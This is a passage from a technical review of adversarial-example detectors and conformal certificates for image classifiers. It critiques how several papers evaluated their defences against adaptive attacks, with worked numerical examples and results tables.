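| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 |

With λ = 5, the attack evades the detector but rarely changes the classifier's label. Kalita and Singh conclude that, under this objective, an attacker can change the label or keep the prediction stable when the input is perturbed again, but rarely both. They did not test a stronger objective and do not claim robustness.

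The AUROC of 0.09 is weak evidence of evasion, because 94% of the pictures behind it kept their label. The attack had mostly made harmless pictures more stable. The other 6% would have contributed only 0.06 to the AUROC even if the detector had ranked all of them as more suspicious than every clean picture. At 8/255, 9% of the pictures changed label, and ranking all of those above every clean picture would have given an AUROC of at least 0.09. The actual AUROC was lower, so some of them must have evaded the detector.

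The low success rate may also come from the objective itself. At the start, the network's current label is the true one, so the stability term rewards copies that look like the true class. Suppose λ is 5 and the six copies always get the same probabilities as the picture:

| State of the picture | Objective |
|---|---|
| Cat with probability 0.7 (start) | −1.43 |
| Cat with probability 0.5, still the top class | −2.77 |
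| Cat with probability 0.9 | −0.42 |
| Dog with probability 0.99, cat with 0.01 | 4.55 |

An image classified confidently as a dog has by far the highest objective value, but every small step towards it lowers the objective at first. A search that follows the gradient therefore changes the picture so that it is classified more confidently as a cat instead.

An attacker could avoid this by choosing a target class in advance and lowering the cross-entropy for that class on the picture and all its copies. Both terms would then move the picture towards dog from the first step. Carlini and Wagner beat the dropout detector in a similar way, by finding inputs that many versions of the network classified as the target label. The prediction for a picture deep inside the dog class is likely to be both confident and stable, so passing a margin test as well may take little extra work.

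The rows for λ = 1 are more informative. The attack changed most labels there and reduced the AUROC to 0.67, despite the flaw in its objective.

### A certificate from calibration pictures

Kalita and Singh use the same inequality to certify that none of the six changes will flip a picture's label. Their *conformal* method sets the threshold from measurements on a sample of pictures:

1. Take a set of calibration pictures, which need no labels. For each one, find the change that moves the logits farthest, and multiply that distance by √2.
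2. Choose a risk level β. With n calibration pictures, take the m-th smallest result as the threshold, where m is (n + 1)(1 − β), rounded up.
3. Certify a new picture if its logit margin is above the threshold. This takes one run of the network, with no altered copies.

Suppose nine calibration pictures give the values 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.6, 2.0, 2.3, 2.8, 3.5 and 6.0, and β is 20%. Then m is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the threshold is the eighth value, 3.5. The method certifies a picture with a margin of 5 but not one with a margin of 3.

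A certified picture has a margin above 3.5, and it can flip only if its value from step 1 is at least that margin. If the new picture comes from the same source as the other nine, its value is equally likely to hold any rank among the ten. Only a value in the top two can be above 3.5, so the chance that a picture is certified and flips is at most 20%.

Kalita and Singh tested the certificate in 84 runs with frozen networks, using 1,000 calibration pictures in each:

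| Risk level | Pictures certified | Certified but flipped, average | Certified but flipped, worst run | Accuracy, certified | Accuracy, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% | 0.00% | 0.1% | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 5% | 23.2% | 0.02% | 0.3% | 98.9% | 82.6% |
| 10% | 29.5% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 99.2% | 81.4% |

No run exceeded its risk level. But at the 5% level, the method certified only 1.2% of CIFAR-10 pictures on average for convolutional networks, so the guarantee would typically have held even if every certified picture had flipped. The measured flip rate is better evidence, because only about one certified picture in a thousand flipped at that level.

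An attacker breaks the assumption that the new picture comes from the same source as the calibration pictures. In the example, suppose an attack makes the model label a cat picture as a dog with a margin of 8, above the threshold of 3.5. Blurring undoes part of the attack, lowering the dog logit by 5 and raising the cat logit by 5. The cat now leads by 2, so the certified label has flipped. The logits moved by 7.07, which gives a value of 10, higher than any of the nine calibration pictures. A natural picture would have the highest of the ten values only one time in ten, but an attacker can produce such pictures every time.

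Like a Lipschitz certificate, this guarantee can hold for a wrong label. The 98.9% accuracy on certified pictures was measured on natural ones, so we can't assume it holds for adversarial ones.

At test time, the method uses only a picture's margin, so it is another rule that rejects low margins. Kalita and Singh did not test it on attacked pictures. Plain PGD tends to make attacked pictures more confident than clean ones, so the rule would probably certify them more often. Adding attacked pictures to the calibration set would restore the guarantee only if future attackers used the same attack and attacked pictures made up the same share of inputs.

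### Inconsistency between layers

The strong result for feature movement suggests looking inside the network. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) compared clean pictures with altered versions, layer by layer. The difference between the two versions grew unusually fast at one or more layers for 87.5% of pictures under attack, compared with 3.6% under cropping, flipping and random noise.

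A detector in use doesn't have the clean version, so Yun and colleagues compute two scores from the incoming picture alone, using parts that they fit to clean pictures:

- *Recovery testing* uses small networks to reconstruct the outputs of earlier layers from the output of the last hidden layer. The score is high when the errors are large and concentrated in a few layers.
- *Logit-layer testing* applies a few learned transformations to the picture and compares the change in the prediction with the change in the intermediate features. It also multiplies the change in the prediction by the *entropy* of the original prediction, which is near zero when one class has almost all the probability.

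The detector converts each score to a number of standard deviations, based on its rank among clean pictures, then adds the squares of these numbers. If one score is 2 standard deviations above the median and the other is 1 below, the total is 4 + 1 = 5. Because the numbers are squared, the detector also treats unusually low scores as suspicious.

The entropy factor may make part of this detector a test for implausibly high confidence. An attack that creates a huge margin brings the entropy close to zero, which should make the logit-layer score unusually low. When Yun and colleagues removed the entropy factor, that score's AUROC against PGD fell from 0.986 to 0.594. If the score fell because it had relied on these huge margins, an attacker could avoid much of the detection by capping the margin.

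The detector caught 99.3% of PGD attacks at 8/255 that weren't designed to evade it, on a CIFAR-10 network, while flagging 5% of clean pictures. Yun and colleagues then ran two attacks that were designed to evade it. One was the orthogonal attack of Bryniarski and colleagues. The other used 50 steps to optimize a weighted sum in which the detector's score had weight λ. The table gives the share of correctly classified pictures on which each attack failed, either because the network still classified the picture correctly or because the detector flagged it.

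| Attack | Budget | 5% false positives | 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 0.01 | 75.4% | 99.6% |
| Orthogonal | 8/255 | 33.7% | 80.8% |
| Weighted sum, λ = 0.25 | 8/255 | 23.4% | 74.8% |
| Weighted sum, λ = 0.5 | 8/255 | 22.6% | 73.0% |
| Weighted sum, λ = 1 | 8/255 | 20.7% | 68.5% |
| Weighted sum, λ = 1, adversarially trained network | 8/255 | 93.3% | 96.3% |

These attacks were strong enough to show that the detector doesn't protect an ordinary network. At a 5% false positive rate, 79% of attacks with λ = 1 caused a wrong label and went undetected, and a stronger attack could only raise that share.

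The 93.3% for the adversarially trained network is much less certain, because the attack failed there and a stronger one might have succeeded. The attack improved each time λ increased, but the researchers stopped at λ = 1. They also averaged the results of five runs, while an attacker would keep the best result for each picture. In another test by Yun and colleagues, with three other adversarially trained networks, the combined system withstood only 75% to 83% of adaptive attacks. They list stronger optimization and more restarts as future work.

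Their detector withstood 97.6% of attacks by a gradient-free method, but that method never queried the detector's score, so the result is weak evidence of how the detector would perform against an attacker who tries to evade it.

The detector can also flag pictures with ordinary damage as attacks. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean pictures, it flagged 79% of pixelated pictures and 35% of noisy ones. Resetting the threshold on pictures with the same damage brought both rates back to about 5%, but an operator can only do this if they know about the damage in advance.

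### Testing pictures in batches

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies a noise test to whole batches of pictures. It uses two statistics to compare the features of a batch with those of known clean pictures. Kaya and colleagues had already defeated earlier detectors that worked on sets of pictures.

The first statistic compares how widely the features spread in the batch and among clean pictures. With the exponential similarity that Zhou and colleagues use, a picture's similarity to itself is 1, so the spread of a set is 1 minus the average similarity between different pictures. If that average is 0.5 among clean pictures and 0.3 in the batch, the spreads are 0.5 and 0.7, and the statistic is their squared difference, 0.04.

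The second statistic measures how the features respond to noise. USAD adds noise with a standard deviation of one brightness step to each picture 200 times. It records how the features vary together, then compares these patterns between the two sets.

USAD combines the two statistics, taking into account how they vary on clean batches. To set the threshold, it pools the batch with the clean pictures, splits the pool at random 100 times and recomputes the combined statistic for each split. It flags the batch if the original statistic is above about 95% of those from the random splits, which keeps false alarms near 5%.

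Zhou and colleagues' adaptive attack raises the cross-entropy for the true labels while lowering the statistic that the defender uses. These are the shares of batches flagged on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, when every picture in the batch was an attack:

| Statistic and attack | 10 pictures | 20 pictures | 50 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAD, ordinary PGD | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| USAD, adaptive | 81.8% | 99.8% | 100% |
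| Feature spread alone, adaptive | 18.6% | 32.6% | 61.4% |
| Response to noise alone, adaptive | 38.8% | 71.4% | 91.4% |

They take this as strong robustness and argue that larger batches overcome adaptive attacks. The attack was too weak to support that. It took only five steps, each a fifth of the budget. Starting from the original picture, a pixel reaches the limit only if all five steps go the same way, so any step spent on evading the detector can leave part of the budget unused. The settings of the three weighted-sum attacks compare as follows:

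| Detector attacked | Steps | Total distance a pixel can travel | Weights on the detector's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalita and Singh | 20 | 2.5 ε | 1 and 5 |
| Yun and colleagues | 50 | 3.2 ε | 0.25, 0.5 and 1 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 5 | 1 ε | 1 |

The attack on USAD can't move a pixel the full 2ε from one edge of the budget to the other. Zhou and colleagues also fix the weight at 1 in their objective, whereas Kaya and colleagues found that the weight mattered a great deal in their attack, though the weights aren't on a common scale. A convincing test would use hundreds of steps and several weights, and would report how many pictures still fooled the classifier.

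An attacker may not need to optimize against USAD to evade it. When Zhou and colleagues mixed ordinary PGD attacks with clean pictures in batches of 50, USAD flagged 90% of the batches with 20 attacked pictures but only 35% of those with 10. With a single attacked picture in each batch, USAD would presumably flag close to 5% of batches, which is its false alarm rate.
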